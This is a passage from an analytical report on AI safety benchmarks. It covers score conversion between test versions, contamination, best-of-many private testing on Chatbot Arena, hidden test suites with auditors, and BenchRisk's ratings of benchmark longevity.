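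Contamination is a more serious threat. Suppose P's developer had trained it on the old suite, and its score there would otherwise have been 84 instead of 90. By the same formula, P would score only 79.6 on the new suite, while Q and R would still score 76 and 67. The best-fitting line through the observed scores is now

new = 0.63 × old + 23.8,

and the newcomer's 80 converts to 89.2 instead of 84.4. One exposed reference model has added nearly 5 points to the score of a model that never saw the old suite. The evaluators might not notice, because all three reference models are still within 2 points of the line.

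If exposure had raised all three old scores by the same amount, the points would fit a line perfectly, and every converted score would be too high by that amount. Good reference models are therefore ones that finished training before the old suite existed. Open-weight models are particularly suitable because evaluators can keep copies.

For a composite index, evaluators should link scores on the old and new tests separately for each dimension before applying the weights, since the new items may be harder on one dimension and easier on another. They can also skip the conversion and report separate scores for each version of the test, as ARC Prize does. Readers then don't have to rely on a conversion that may be wrong, but they can't follow one number over many years.

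### One entry per model

Even a secret suite gives misleading scores if developers can test their models repeatedly and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer enters ten equally safe versions of a model, and chance makes their index scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2 points above the versions' true level on average, which is more than the gap between first and last place in the made-up table.

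The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the results of such tests.

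The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much a second attempt could help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so it implies only a small gain in quality even though it moves a model up several places.

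The two sides also disagree about how much developers can gain from many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage disappears as users cast new votes on the released model. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Arena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

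Arena also denies that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It says any developer could test several variants. The leaderboard rules that LMSYS (2024) published did describe private tests, which a developer could end by withdrawing the model. Willison, a software developer and blogger, criticised an earlier reply from Arena for ignoring the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants. Those scores would show whether a good result was typical or the best of many.

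The rules have since become stricter in some respects. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, developers can still test several variants privately. But if a model was tested privately before its release, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers also can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

A safety index with a fixed hidden test suite needs stricter rules than Chatbot Arena because it has no new votes to correct a lucky score. Retesting the chosen model on reserve items would remove the luck from its score. Allowing only one official entry per model would prevent the problem, but evaluators would have to stop developers from entering the same model under several names.

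Singh and colleagues recommend limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three, and permanently publishing every result. Private attempts also give developers more of the test material. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard.

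Developers have a legitimate reason to want private tests, which help them fix problems before release. A practice set like AILuminate's lets them do this without using up the official items or collecting several official scores.

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic that includes safety among its subjects, shows how evaluators can openly withdraw results when a test goes wrong. Two of its published runs had scores close to zero on one part of the test, which indicated a technical failure. In one of them, the model scored below random guessing on that part but did well on the other. The team publicly withdrew both results, kept the cancelled certificates on record and tested the models again. When it later reran all 27 models with improved software, it also kept the earlier valid results. Observers can therefore see every attempt and the reason for each withdrawal.

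### Secrecy and outside checking

Private test items protect scores from contamination, but they also make evaluators harder to criticize. When OpenAI reported flaws in SWE-bench Verified, anyone could look up the tasks and judge the finding. Outsiders could not do this with a hidden suite. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that hidden evaluations by private companies therefore carry risks, such as a conflict of interest when a company ranks models and also sells services to their developers.

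Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content (its prompts, answer keys and scoring rules) private while publishing its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, an American university admissions test whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Tests for language models need more protection than the SAT because a developer's server can store all the questions, while a student forgets most of them.

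This proposal hides too much for a composite index. Truong and colleagues count the rule for combining results as part of the hidden content, but readers need the weights to understand what the index measures. Hiding the weights temporarily could still be useful. In an economic model the paper describes, an organisation announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random, so a developer can't concentrate on whichever dimension counts most. This can work better than any set of weights known in advance if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the organisation about which scores it can raise most easily. An index maker could publish a fingerprint of the chosen weights before the tests and reveal the weights with the results.

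A trusted auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could check a test hidden from the public by inspecting a random sample of items, comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human experts and rerunning a few models. Even a small sample is useful. If 5% of the items are faulty, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. Estimating the share of faulty items accurately would take a sample of several hundred items.

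Readers need to know how much the auditors examined. ARC Prize's panel of three academics reviews its methods and policy, but not every result. Mizan gives each run a certificate with a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets anyone confirm that nobody has altered a published score, but not that the score was correct. Auditors could also leak test items, and an index maker who chooses and pays them may not get the most critical ones. Publishing test items after retiring them, as Libra-Leaderboard does, lets everyone check the auditors' work later.

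### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. Their method, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions. It groups the failures into five dimensions. One of these, longevity, concerns whether scores stay meaningful as developers learn about the test.

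BenchRisk starts by assuming that every failure will happen. The risk of a failure is its severity, from 0 to 1, multiplied by its likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for each reduction in risk. For example, unlimited testing by developers has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, which the researchers estimate makes this failure 70% less likely. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The researchers then convert the total for each dimension to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives results for six of the benchmarks.

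| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-Public | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 28 | 26 | 36 | 55 | 30 |

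Most of the benchmarks scored lowest on longevity. Only AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private scored above 28. BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, which together make up two fifths of the HELM Safety average, scored 0 and 5. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic researchers' goals, since conferences encourage them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

BenchRisk scores the private version of ARC-AGI 43 points higher than the public one for longevity and no lower on any other dimension. But none of its five dimensions specifically covers whether outsiders can check the results, so these scores may understate the drawbacks of secrecy. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that some precautions make a benchmark less useful for science, and recommend those precautions only for benchmarks that inform real decisions.

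There is also little evidence yet that a high longevity score predicts how long a benchmark stays useful. Only seven benchmarks had suitable data. Scores on ARC-AGI-Private rose more slowly than scores on the others, but the researchers consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion.

AILuminate's first place deserves some caution because several of BenchRisk's authors, including McGregor, also worked on AILuminate. The scores also depend on judgement. When five of BenchRisk's authors scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. In future, benchmark makers will be able to score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, which may add inside knowledge but also lets them overrate their own work. An index maker can still use the list of failures as a checklist without relying on the ranking.
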